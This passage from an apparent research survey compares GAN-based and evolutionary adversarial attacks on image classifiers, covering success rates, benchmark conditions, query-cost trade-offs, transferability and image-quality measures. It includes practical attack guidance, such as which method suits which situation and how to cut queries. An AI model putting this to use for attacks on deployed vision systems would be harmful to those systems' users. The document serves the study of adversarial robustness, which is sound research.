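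They also offer a proof that AT-GAN's images follow nearly the same distribution as real ones, under the ideal condition that $L_d$ approaches zero. Their results show that this condition was not met. Undefended model A misclassifies 0.9% of real digits, and it would misclassify about the same share of AT-GAN's digits if they had the same distribution. It misclassified 98.7% of them, so their distribution must be very different, although the images may look like real digits.

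*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs (2019)* also starts from a pretrained GAN and trains it further against the target. It reports a success rate of about 80%, and its method works with large generators such as BigGAN and extends to ImageNet. Adversarial training quickly stopped the latent search of Song and colleagues but failed against the adaptive generator. A classifier can learn to handle the range of images that a fixed GAN can generate, but a generator that continues to train can move outside that range.

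How much these successes mean depends on how much the attack may change the picture. Ding, Thakur and Li deliberately relaxed this limit in *AdvFoolGen*. Their generator takes a photograph and a layer of noise, compresses both and builds a whole new image, and the loss trains it to push the classifier towards the two classes it considered least likely. On CIFAR-10, AdvFoolGen fooled a VGG-19 network 68.5% to 78.36% of the time, less than any of the five established attacks it was compared with. After adversarial training, it still fooled the network about 60% to 65% of the time, while the best of the others managed only 41%. But the changes to the pictures are easy to see, and Ding and colleagues place their images between adversarial samples and the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues. A classifier's answer is not clearly an error if people cannot agree on what the picture shows, and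 Ding and colleagues concede that it would be unfair to judge a defence by the original labels.

### Generators without a discriminator

AdvGAN, AI-GAN and AdvFoolGen are GANs in the strict sense, with an added loss for fooling the classifier. Zhao et al. and Song et al. also trained GANs, but they find their adversarial images through a search that does not change the trained GAN. AT-GAN is trained as a GAN only in its first stage. Its later training has no discriminator, and the target classifier does not serve as one because it does not learn in response to the generator.

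Many later attacks have no discriminator at any stage, although surveys and citations often group them with GANs. They return to perturbing existing images, with a hard limit on how much each pixel can change to keep the image recognisable. They aim to make images that fool other models as well as the source model, which the attacker owns.

Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, trace how the training loss developed. The early method GAP maximised the source model's classification error, and CDA refined this by comparing the outputs for the original and altered images. Both depend on the last layer, where networks differ most in how they separate the classes. LTP and BIA use a middle layer instead. They train the generator to make the altered image's features at that layer, the network's intermediate description of the image, as different as possible from those of the original. LTP measures the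 difference by squared distance, and BIA by the angle between the two sets of features. Different networks tend to detect similar textures and shapes in their middle layers, so an image that disrupts these features in one network is more likely to fool others.

Nakka and Alahi noticed that such generators put almost the same circular texture on every photograph. They examined a layer of a VGG16 network with 512 channels (which they call neurons), each of which responds to some pattern, such as vertical stripes. LTP's perturbations left about 424 of the channels largely undisturbed, and the eight most disturbed all responded to similar circular patterns. The perturbations would have little effect on a target model that relied little on such patterns.

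NAT therefore trains a separate generator for each channel. For channel $j$ of layer $l$, the generator maximises

$$\big\| f_l^{\,j}(x) - f_l^{\,j}(x_a) \big\|_2^2$$

where $x_a$ is the altered image and $f_l^{\,j}$ is the output of that one channel. Full training of 512 generators would have cost too much. Nakka and Alahi first trained each on about 3% of the ImageNet training set, at 15 minutes apiece, or 128 hours in all. They ranked the generators by how well their images fooled another network, DenseNet121, and trained the best 40 on the full set.

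They tested the result on 41 ImageNet models with a limit of 10 levels out of 255. The figures are average fooling rates, the share of images whose predicted label changed:

| Target models | GAP | CDA | BIA | LTP | NAT, 1 query | NAT, 10 queries | NAT, 40 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional | 59.2% | 60.9% | 64.8% | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 7 transformers | 16.0% | 17.9% | 18.9% | 15.5% | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |
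| 18 hybrid or efficient | 27.2% | 34.2% | 32.7% | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |

The column for one query is the fair comparison, because with ten queries the attacker submits images from ten generators and needs only one to work, while each older method had one generator and one try. With one query, NAT's first image still beat LTP's by about 14 percentage points on average over the 41 models, though BIA did slightly better than NAT on AlexNet and two of the transformers.

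Nakka and Alahi used DenseNet121 to help choose the generators, and it was also one of the 41 targets, which gives NAT a small advantage. When they used VGG16 itself to choose, the rates at 40 queries fell by at most about two points. This is weaker evidence about the single-query rate, which depends heavily on which generator ranks first.

The perturbations also worked on classifiers for other kinds of images. Nine networks that identify bird species, aircraft or cars had an average accuracy of 90.81% on unaltered pictures. One NAT image reduced this to 40.94%, compared with 50.06% for LTP and 44.05% for FACL, a more recent method that also uses the frequency content of the image. With 40 tries, NAT reduced average accuracy to 12.38%.

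Transformers are still hard to fool. Three out of four images failed on the first try, and all the generators were trained against one convolutional network. Nakka and Alahi suggest training against several source models, but this would multiply the computation required, which already kept them from trying a second layer of VGG16.

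## Which method fools classifiers more often, and at what cost?

Published success rates rarely show which method is the stronger attack, because nearly every pair of results was measured under different conditions. NAT's first image fooled convolutional ImageNet networks 84% of the time, and GenAttack, a genetic algorithm, succeeded in 96.5% of its attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. NAT's generators trained on a different network from the ones they fooled, and any wrong label counted as a success. GenAttack had to reach one chosen class, but it sent its target hundreds of queries for each image and could change each pixel value by more.

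### Why published success rates cannot be ranked

In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 black-box attacks by what the attacker can see and what data the attacker already has. Most attacks that use genetic algorithms or evolution strategies need class scores but no data. AdvGAN needs class scores and a large collection of images like the target's training images. If AdvGAN outperforms a genetic algorithm in a test, the extra data may be the reason.

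The perturbation limit matters at least as much. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran the same attacks on ImageNet under limits from 1/255 to 32/255, and Square Attack's success rate rose from 31% to 100%. The same attack can therefore look weak or perfect depending on the limit, which headlines and abstracts often omit.

Targeted attacks are so much harder that Zheng and colleagues allowed them 100,000 queries per image instead of 10,000. With the lower limit, most of the attacks would not have produced even one adversarial image. Success rates also depend on the image and the network. For some photographs, almost every attack failed, apparently because those photographs lie far from any decision boundary. Newer networks such as ConvNeXt and the transformer ViT took more queries to fool, or were fooled less often, than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which much of the older literature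 uses.

Results for the same attack can also differ between tests. In the test with different limits, NES succeeded on only 79% of images at 32/255, while every other attack reached 100%. When Roith and colleagues ran NES against ResNet-50, it succeeded on 99.8% of images at 0.05, less than half that limit. They searched a coarse grid, which probably explains much of the difference.

The table below lists the main test conditions beside each rate. Each limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures for LTP and M3D, two attacks that train a generator, come from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that never query the target classifier.

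| Attack | What the attacker uses | Images and network | Limit | Goal | Queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | Class scores | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | Chosen class | 804 (median) | 96.5% |
| GenAttack | Class scores | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.05 | Chosen class | 11,081 (median) | 100% |
| Diagonal CMA-ES (Roith and colleagues) | Class scores | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | Chosen class | 840 (mean) | 100% |
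| CMA-ES (Qiu and colleagues) | Class scores | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | Chosen class | 5,485 (mean) | 77.1% |
| CMA-ES (Qiu and colleagues) | Class scores | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | Any wrong class | 294 (mean) | 99.9% |
| AdvGAN | Target's gradients, in training | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.03 | Chosen class | None | 99.3% |
| AdvGAN | Copy of the target | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.03 | Chosen class | Training queries not reported | 81.8% |
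| NAT | A different network | ImageNet, 16 convolutional networks | 0.04 | Any wrong class | 1 | 84.0% |
| LTP (Wang and colleagues) | A different network | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.06 | Any wrong class | None | 98.8% |
| M3D (Wang and colleagues) | Different networks | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.06 | Chosen class | None | 59.0% |
| Latent search (Song and colleagues) | Target's gradients | MNIST, robustly trained network | None | Chosen class | None | 85.2% |

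The two targeted attacks on Inception-v3 are the most useful to compare. GenAttack succeeded every time and M3D 59% of the time, although M3D could make slightly larger changes to the images. The main difference is that only GenAttack could test its images on the target, typically about 11,000 times each.

On CIFAR-10, AdvGAN nearly matched the evolutionary attacks under a tighter limit on changes to the image, but only when it trained on the target classifier's gradients. When it trained using a copy of the classifier instead, its success rate fell to 81.8%. The evolutionary attacks, which also had no access to the target's gradients, reached 96.5% and 100%. Their looser limit accounts for some of that lead, but these studies don't show how much.

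### What a fair test keeps the same

Zheng and colleagues built BlackboxBench to remove such differences. It contains 29 attacks that query the target network and 30 that rely on transfer. On ImageNet, every query attack is tested on the same 1,000 photographs, one from each class, with the same limit of 0.03 and the same cap on queries. A targeted attack must make the network choose the class it originally ranked in the middle for that photograph, so no attack gets an easy class. The benchmark includes both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

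A thousand photographs seem to be enough to give stable overall results. When Zheng and colleagues drew five different sets of that size, the overall results hardly changed, although results for single images varied widely. That variation is another reason to distrust small differences in studies that used 20 or 90 attacks.

One of their choices is less helpful: they average queries over successful attacks only, which flatters attacks that fail on the difficult images.

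It is harder to give two attacks the same knowledge than to test them on the same images. Suya and colleagues re-examined ODS-RGF, an attack that uses four surrogate models (networks the attacker owns) to guide its queries. Its developers had compared it with Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models in the simplest way they could think of. They made adversarial images on the surrogates, submitted them to the target classifier, and ran Square Attack only on those that failed.

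| Attack | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, four surrogates | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after transfer, four surrogates | 100% | 117 |

The older attack now needed less than a tenth as many queries as the newer one. Comparisons between generators and evolutionary search can be flawed in the same way, because the generator nearly always uses training images and a surrogate model that the evolutionary attack could also have used.

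Suya and colleagues also recommend measuring running time. Among label-only attacks, one based on Bayesian optimisation did better than the simpler RayS when queries were few, but RayS was far more successful in the same computing time. An attacker who pays for each query would therefore favour the Bayesian attack, while one who has the model on a local machine inside an encrypted enclave would favour RayS.

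Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images as files before testing them, because an attacker usually has to send a file, and saving rounds each pixel value to one of 256 levels. Many studies instead test the images as arrays of exact decimal numbers.

Neither benchmark shows which method is better. BlackboxBench includes NES and a label-only evolutionary attack, but none of its 30 transfer attacks trains a generator. Wang and colleagues test generators but no evolved images. A proper comparison would give both methods the same images, the same surrogate models and the same total query limit. The generator could use its queries for training, and the evolutionary algorithm could use its queries for searching.

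### Queries for each image or training for all of them

Training a generator on the target's answers pays off only if there are enough images to attack. If training takes $T$ queries and the search takes $q$ queries per image on average, the two cost the same at

$$N = \frac{T}{q}$$

images. Suppose, purely for illustration, that training takes 100,000 queries and a search takes 500. The break-even point is 200 images. For 50 images, the search would use 25,000 queries and the generator 100,000. For 1,000 images, the search would use 500,000 and the generator still only 100,000.

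This assumes that the generator never fails. If it fools the target on 80% of the images and the attacker uses the search for the rest, the totals are equal when

$$100{,}000 + 0.2N \times 500 = 500N$$

which gives 250 images. The true figure would probably be higher, since the images left over are likely to be harder than average and to need more than 500 queries each.

The value of $q$ has to be a mean that includes failed attacks. GenAttack's published medians are unsuitable because a few images that take tens of thousands of queries can make up most of the total without changing the median. Roith and colleagues report suitable means for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, in which none of the three methods below failed.

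Few measured figures exist for $T$, and none for AdvGAN. The nearest figure that Suya and colleagues give is for a different task, copying a classifier without any of its training data. DisGUIDE, a method for this task, trains a generator to produce the images it submits, and needs at least 4 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 model. The attacker could then train an attack generator on the copy without querying the original classifier again.

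| Search method | Mean queries per image | Break-even if training takes 100,000 queries (assumed) | Break-even if copying takes 4 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 494 | 202 images | 8,100 images |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 840 | 119 images | 4,800 images |
| NES | 1,823 | 55 images | 2,200 images |

The last column is a minimum for an attacker who starts with no data, and it rests on the generous assumption that every image made on the copy also fools the original. An attacker who already has suitable images should need far fewer queries. If AdvGAN's copy learned from 50,000 images, and the attacker submitted each image once unaltered and then once in altered form in each of ten rounds, training would take 550,000 queries. AdvGAN would then need fewer queries in total than diagonal CMA-ES after about 650 images. The 50,000 training images and ten rounds are again assumptions.

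The break-even point changes almost fourfold depending on the search method, so a generator that seems worth training when compared with NES may not be when compared with CBO.

Generators such as LTP and NAT train entirely on other networks, so they need fewer queries than an evolutionary attack, even for the first image. However, their training requires data and computing time, including 128 hours of preliminary training for NAT. An evolutionary attack needs no training, and the attacker's computer does little more than create and sort candidates.

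### Transfer to networks the attacker cannot query

Wang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a limit of 16/255, or about 0.06. They tested attacks on four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences, and measured the success rate as the share of altered images that the target got wrong. They grouped seven attacks as generation-based, but not all of these are GANs. DiffAttack, for instance, alters a photograph in the latent space of a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. GE-AdvGAN is a variant of AdvGAN that modifies the gradients used to train the generator. The last column below is the average over all 13 targets.

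| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 99.8% | 98.8% | 53.5% | 94.1% | 41.1% | 75.1% |
| CDA | 99.2% | 95.9% | 38.3% | 68.7% | 42.1% | 69.6% |
| DSVA | 90.3% | 89.3% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 42.5% | 58.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 90.1% | 79.8% | 18.1% | 27.0% | 41.2% | 52.2% |
| DiffAttack | 51.3% | 47.1% | 30.7% | 47.1% | 45.7% | 48.2% |
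| ADA | 89.4% | 75.9% | 18.1% | 39.5% | 38.4% | 44.1% |
| FAP | 68.4% | 46.4% | 16.0% | 32.6% | 41.8% | 42.9% |

LTP did best overall, beating GE-AdvGAN by 23 percentage points. The margin may partly reflect which network each generator trained on. Wang and colleagues say they made their samples on ResNet-50 unless they specify otherwise. But GE-AdvGAN and ADA fooled ResNet-50 only about 70% of the time and VGG-16 about 90%, which would be strange if ResNet-50 had been the source network.

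LTP's results on transformers also differ sharply from earlier ones. It averaged 79% over the four transformers in this test, while Nakka and Alahi had measured 15.5% over seven, with a perturbation limit of 10/255 and a different selection of networks. Either figure alone would be misleading about how well the attack transfers.

Against the adversarially trained network, all seven attacks scored between 38% and 46%, and so did a basic gradient attack that hardly transferred to other networks. These scores probably include many photographs that the network gets wrong without any attack. Zheng and colleagues list accuracies of 54.5% and 64% on unaltered ImageNet photographs for two ResNet-50 networks trained this way, which means error rates of 45.5% and 36%.

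The targeted results support this reading, because an ordinary mistake seldom lands on the attacker's chosen class. Wang and colleagues tested three generators built for targeted attacks:

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3D | 89.2% | 59.0% | 32.5% | 0.2% | 46.8% |
| TTP | 71.8% | 32.8% | 8.0% | 0.2% | 29.9% |
| AIM | 51.6% | 15.7% | 12.2% | 0.1% | 23.2% |

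Targeted transfer failed almost completely against the adversarially trained network. M3D did best on the other networks, probably because it trains against two models at once and penalises disagreement between them, which makes it harder for the generator to rely on weaknesses found in only one.

Attacks that use the gradients of a surrogate model also need no queries, and generators are not clearly better. One such attack, OPS, computes a separate perturbation for each image and averaged 91.2% in the untargeted test. Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons between categories can mislead, partly because attackers can combine the methods. Many of the strongest gradient attacks also process many altered copies of each image, whereas a trained generator needs a single pass.

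There is much less evidence on how well evolved images transfer. The closest entry in this benchmark is LPM, which uses differential evolution to choose which parts of a photograph to hide while a gradient attack computes the perturbation. It averaged 39.7%, compared with 38.3% for the gradient attack it builds on. Because the perturbation comes from gradients, the result is weak evidence of how well evolved images transfer.

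Most of the digits that Vidnerová and Neruda evolved against one support vector machine fooled another, so evolutionary attacks can transfer between models. But this evidence comes from a few noisy digits and two closely related models, which are very different from photographs and deep networks.

The usual evolutionary attacks may well transfer poorly. GenAttack stops as soon as the target gives the wanted label, so its image may lie only just across that network's decision boundary. Suya and colleagues found that stopping early makes transfer attacks less successful. Success on the attacker's own models reached 100% almost at once, while success on the target kept rising for much longer. With more iterations, one gradient attack's success on the target rose from less than 20% to nearly 80%. An evolutionary attack could also continue past its first success, but each further step would require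 more queries.

Crude patterns may be an exception. In tests by Suya and colleagues, Square Attack's random starting pattern fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of images before the attack had received any feedback. The pattern did not depend on the network, so it should work about as well on similar ones. It is also a useful baseline because the tests' default limit matched that of the transfer benchmark, where FAP and DiffAttack fooled Inception-v3 only 46% to 47% of the time.

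Choosing a surrogate of the same type as the target does not guarantee transfer either. Zheng and colleagues tested 144 pairs of networks and found strong transfer between ConvNeXt, a convolutional family, and Swin, a transformer family. Transfer was more closely related to the similarity of the perturbations that fooled each network than to network type. An attacker who cannot query the target cannot measure this similarity directly.

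### Which attack suits which situation

For a single image, evolutionary search works better than a GAN when the target returns class scores. It can improve on failed attempts and needs no training data. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it almost always succeeded, using a few hundred to two thousand queries. If any wrong class will do, Square Attack usually needs even fewer. When the attacker has surrogate models, it helps to try transferred images first, which reduced Square Attack's queries by 95% in the test by Suya and colleagues.

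For thousands of images, a generator tends to be the better choice if some failures are acceptable. It could become the better choice anywhere from dozens of images to several thousand, depending mainly on how much suitable data the attacker already has. If every image has to succeed, it makes sense to use the generator first and run an evolutionary search only on the images where it fails.

If the attacker cannot query the target, evolution loses its main advantage. It could still run against a surrogate model, but the attacker has the surrogate's gradients, which evolutionary search does not use. A generator or a gradient-based transfer attack is therefore the natural choice. Either can work very well on ordinary convolutional networks when any wrong label is enough, but success is much less certain on transformers or when the attacker needs a particular label.

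An evolutionary search can work from labels alone, and Dong and colleagues count this ability to use limited outputs among its strengths. But Suya and colleagues found that at 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded in about 20% of targeted attacks, while attacks with full scores succeeded nearly every time. Among the label-only attacks in BlackboxBench, CISA, which also uses a surrogate model, did best overall. RayS did best among the random-search attacks, a group in which Zheng and colleagues include the evolutionary attack. An attacker could also train a generator using a copy of the classifier that has learned from its labels, but each label would give the copy less information than a full set of scores.

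Attacks that query the target have a clear advantage over transfer attacks against robustly trained classifiers. Ensemble adversarial training, an early defence, lowered GenAttack's success rate by only five percentage points. In targeted tests with up to 100,000 queries, the best score-based attack in BlackboxBench lost only 10 to 15 percentage points against defended networks, and RayS's success rate stayed above 70%. One of the two adversarially trained networks in that test had been trained only against changes of 1/255, far below the attack's limit of 0.03, so stronger training might have worked better. Attacks transferred very poorly from ordinary to robustly trained networks. Zheng and colleagues found that the two kinds of network respond to different levels of detail in an image, so a generator would do better to train on a robust surrogate. AT-GAN and latent search had high success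 rates against robust MNIST networks, but those results aren't comparable because the images had no fixed limit on pixel changes.

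## Which method's images look more natural?

GenAttack can change each pixel value by at most 5% of its range, while AT-GAN can redraw a whole digit. To compare how natural their images look, it helps to ask separately whether a viewer can see the change, whether the image looks real, and whether it still shows its true class.

If nobody can see the change, the image looks as real as the original and shows the same thing. A visible change can also leave an image looking real or showing the same thing. One white pixel on a black cat is easy to see, but the picture still shows a cat. A generator can thicken the strokes of a "seven", which alters many pixels, and the result can pass for ordinary handwriting. It could also turn a photograph of a cat into a flawless photograph of a dog, which would change the image's true class.

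When an attack alters an existing image, the permitted size of the change probably affects how natural the result looks more than the choice between evolution and a GAN does. If no pixel value can change by more than 1% of its range, even a crude perturbation is hard to see. At 30%, the limit in the MNIST tests of both AdvGAN and GenAttack, either method can leave obvious marks. The method matters more when the attacker limits something other than the size of each change, such as the number of pixels changed, or when a generator builds the whole image.

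### Equal distances, different pictures

Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1, so the $L_2$ size of the change is $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, the limit in AdvGAN's CIFAR-10 tests, gives

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 1.74$$

The two changes are nearly equal by this measure, but the first is an obvious white dot, while the second is spread so thinly that a viewer may miss it.

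Two changes to an image can look different even when they are the same size under several norms. Suppose one attack raises every pixel value by 8/255 and another raises or lowers each value by 8/255 at random. Unless some values hit the limits of the scale, the two changes have the same $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ size, but the first makes the picture slightly brighter and the second makes it grainy.

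The $L_2$ distance also depends on the size of the image. In AdvGAN's test on photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, each color value could change by at most 0.01, less than three of the 255 levels. Changes this small across the whole image can still add up to an $L_2$ distance of 5.2, three times that of the white dot.

### SSIM, LPIPS and FID

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images window by window. Chitic, Leprévost and Bernard, in *Evolutionary algorithms deceive humans and machines at image classification*, use it to guide an evolutionary attack. For a window $a$ of the original and the matching window $b$ of the altered image, it is

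$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by a number close to zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

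SSIM can give different scores to changes that are the same size under the norms. In the table below, every pixel in a greyscale window with an average brightness of 0.5 changes in brightness by 0.03, and the SSIM calculation omits the formula's two constants.

| Change | Window | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel becomes brighter | Any | 0.998 |
| Half the pixels go up and half down, at random | Strong texture (standard deviation 0.20) | 0.99 |
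| Half the pixels go up and half down, at random | Almost smooth (standard deviation 0.05) | 0.85 |

Grain therefore costs little in fur or grass and much more in a clear sky, which fits what people tend to notice.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) also compares two images, but through the features of a trained neural network. It scales both images' features at each position to the same length and measures the distance between them. It then averages these distances over positions and sums them over layers, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Despite its name, LPIPS is a distance, so a lower score means the images are more similar. In *Balancing Image Quality and Attack Effectiveness in Computer Vision*, Areia (2025) treats scores from 0.10 to 0.30 as good similarity and higher scores as a clearly perceptible difference.

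The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images. It runs both sets through Inception-v3, takes the features from a late layer and calculates their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With $r$ for the real images and $g$ for the generated or altered ones,

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

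$\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$. If the real images had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated images had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the result would be $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. The second term penalises a generator whose images vary too little, even if each one looks convincing. Areia considers an FID of up to 10 optimal and 10 to 50 acceptable.

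FID does not check whether an image still shows what it showed before. If an attack on a set with equal numbers of cats and dogs turned every cat into a perfect dog and every dog into a perfect cat, the FID could be close to zero even though every image would have changed class.

Another weakness of LPIPS and FID is that both rely on the features of a neural network, and adversarial perturbations are designed to disturb such features. A change that no person can see might therefore worsen either score, especially if the attack targeted Inception-v3.

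### Why FID favours altered photographs

An attack on existing photographs starts with real fur, shadows and backgrounds. If it changes nothing, the altered set is identical to the original and the FID is zero, and the score rises only as the attack distorts the photographs.

A GAN that starts from random numbers has to produce all of this itself. Even its ordinary, non-adversarial images have an FID above zero, because no trained generator reproduces the distribution of real images exactly. An FID of 20 could therefore mean noticeable damage to photographs in one study and an excellent generator in another.

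A fairer test for images made from scratch would compare them with the same generator's ordinary output. AT-GAN would suit this test because it keeps a copy of the original generator. If the original generator had an FID of 18 and the attacking generator had an FID of 20, the attack would account for only 2 points, and the other 18 would reflect the limits of the GAN.

### Dots, grain, stripes and repeated textures

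Attacks that change only a few pixels leave dots. The one-pixel attack's dot often stands out, especially in an enlarged CIFAR-10 picture. On a large photograph, a viewer might mistake a single dot for the mark of dust or a faulty sensor.

Changes to the whole image usually look like grain. Chitic and colleagues found that the changes made by their evolutionary algorithm covered the picture almost evenly and shifted most pixel values by fewer than 10 levels out of 255. They say the altered images still usually look noisier than the originals.

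Square Attack leaves coloured stripes and squares. At a limit of 0.05, one stripe can be 0.05 above the original and its neighbour 0.05 below, which adds a step of up to 25 levels on the 0–255 scale. Such straight edges are rare in skies and faces, so they are probably easier to notice than grain of the same strength. Art-Attack paints transparent circles, and attacks on a coarse grid produce visible blocks. These attacks search efficiently because they use such patterns, which also make the changes more regular.

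Generators that perturb photographs tend to add similar patterns to different images. Nakka and Alahi, for example, found a circular texture on almost every image. AdvGAN's changes can follow the content of the picture more closely. Xiao and colleagues noticed that its perturbations in black-box attacks on MNIST somewhat highlighted the original digit, which they consider a realistic kind of change.

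Generators that rebuild the whole image make larger errors, such as bent outlines, missing parts or blurred detail. Areia's first model, a convolutional GAN with an added encoder, preserved little more than silhouettes and colours.

### Putting image quality into the fitness

An evolutionary algorithm can use almost any quality measure, because it doesn't need the measure's gradient. *Generating Adversarial Examples with an Optimized Quality* (Khormali, Nyang and Mohaisen, 2020) adds three such measures to an attack called FAQ. FAQ first uses the classifier's gradients to find the pixels that most influence its output, so the attack needs white-box access. It then searches for new values for those pixels only, at most 30 of 784 on MNIST and 70 of 1,024 on CIFAR-10. The search uses particle swarm optimisation, with 300 particles and up to 200 iterations.

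Among candidates that fool the classifier, FAQ looks for the lowest value of

$$O = w_1 O_1 + w_2 O_2 + w_3 O_3 + w_4 O_4$$

$O_1$ is the $L_2$ size of the perturbation. $O_2$ is the difference in the number of edges between the original and altered images. $O_3$ is the $L_2$ size of the perturbation's Fourier transform, which represents the perturbation as a sum of coarse and fine waves. $O_4$ compares histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions in which brightness changes within small blocks of the image.

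Khormali and colleagues ran the attack once with all the weight on $O_1$ and once with weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Each cell shows the result without the quality measures, then with them. Lower values are better.

| Images | $L_2$ size | Edge difference | Fourier measure | HOG difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 3.76 → 3.5 | 2.13 → 1.4 | 102.2 → 99.8 | 0.72 → 0.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.89 → 2.9 | 1.49 → 1.4 | 82.5 → 82.1 | 0.66 → 0.6 |
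| CIFAR-10 | 3.1 → 3.2 | 5.06 → 3.3 | 56.2 → 36.2 | 1.53 → 1.1 |
| Traffic signs | 3.34 → 3.7 | 3.45 → 1.3 | 42.4 → 42.3 | 1.48 → 1.4 |
| Open Images photographs | 3.76 → 3.90 | 3.24 → 1.6 | 112.4 → 107.3 | 1.86 → 1.5 |

The edge difference improved most, falling by about half or more on the traffic signs and the large photographs. But the perturbations became slightly larger on the last three datasets, and the share of altered pixels on the large photographs rose from 2.75% to 6.34%.

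For digits and clothing, $O_3$ measures the same thing as $O_1$, because a Fourier transform preserves the $L_2$ length of a greyscale image up to a constant factor. The edge measure counts edges without recording where they are, so an attack could erase one edge and create another elsewhere without a penalty.

Khormali and colleagues chose these measures partly with automatic filters in mind, such as software in a self-driving car that rejects low-quality images before classifying them. An image with a better score may be more likely to pass such a filter but look no better to a person.

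Chitic and colleagues tested whether a perceptual measure improves the result. They attacked a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 with a population of 160 images that began as copies of the original. The fitness combined the probability of a chosen wrong class with similarity to the original, measured by $L_2$ in one version and by SSIM in the other. The algorithm concentrated first on the wrong class and later on similarity. They ran each version 90 times, using ten originals and nine wrong classes for each original. Every run reached a probability of 95% for the chosen class, after 5 to 124 generations.

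Neither version's images looked clearly better to Chitic and colleagues, probably because both versions used the same mutations, which moved randomly chosen pixels up or down by one level or changed the intensity inside a circle. Selection can only choose among the images that mutation produces, so if nearly all of them are grainy, selecting by SSIM makes little difference. Chitic and colleagues conclude that SSIM would need mutations that affect it and $L_2$ differently. Using SSIM also made each generation about five times slower, at 0.15 seconds against 0.03.

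### Choosing between fewer pixels and a stronger attack

A weighted sum requires the attacker to decide in advance how much one goal is worth relative to another. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024) avoided this in *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* by minimizing two separate scores. While the classifier's label is unchanged, the first score is the gap between its two highest probabilities. Once the label changes, it is the negative of the new label's probability. The second score is the number of altered pixels.

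One candidate dominates another if it is better on at least one score and no worse on the other. The candidates that nothing dominates form the Pareto front. Here are four invented candidates:

| Candidate | First score | Altered pixels | Fools the classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | 60 | Yes |
| B | −0.10 | 25 | Yes |
| C | −0.05 | 40 | Yes |
| D | 0.20 | 8 | No |

B dominates C because it has a lower first score and alters fewer pixels. None of A, B and D dominates another, so these three form the front. Bartlett and colleagues choose the candidate that fools the classifier with the fewest altered pixels, which here is B.

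A weighted sum could have led to a different choice. If each pixel added 0.001 to the first score, A would be chosen, with a total of −0.24. If each added 0.02, D would be chosen, with a total of 0.36, although it doesn't fool the classifier at all.

Bartlett and colleagues compared one single-objective version of differential evolution with four multi-objective versions. They used 150 ImageNet photographs and five networks, with ten runs for each combination. Each run had a population of 20 and lasted at most 600 generations. The single-objective version succeeded most often and was the fastest. NSGA-II, which ranks candidates by dominance and favours those in thinly populated parts of the front, altered the fewest pixels. MOEA/D, which splits the problem into many weighted sums, altered by far the most.

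They also wrote a clean-up program. It picks an altered pixel at random and moves its colour back towards the original in steps, as long as the label stays wrong. If the pixel gets all the way back, the program drops it from the list of changes. These are the results for a photograph of a Welsh springer spaniel:

| Version | Altered pixels | After clean-up | Total colour difference | After clean-up |
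|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-objective | 28 | 3 | 7,438 | 1,086 |
| NSGA-II | 16 | 2 | 4,719 | 549 |
| MOEA/D | 6,098 | 3 | 1,550,187 | 415 |

For NSGA-II, both measures fell by about 88%, although the paper's text gives reductions of 42.86% and 40%. For MOEA/D, 6,095 of the 6,098 altered pixels were unnecessary. Removing them took 7,739 repetitions of the clean-up loop, compared with 47 for NSGA-II, and each step requires another query to the classifier.

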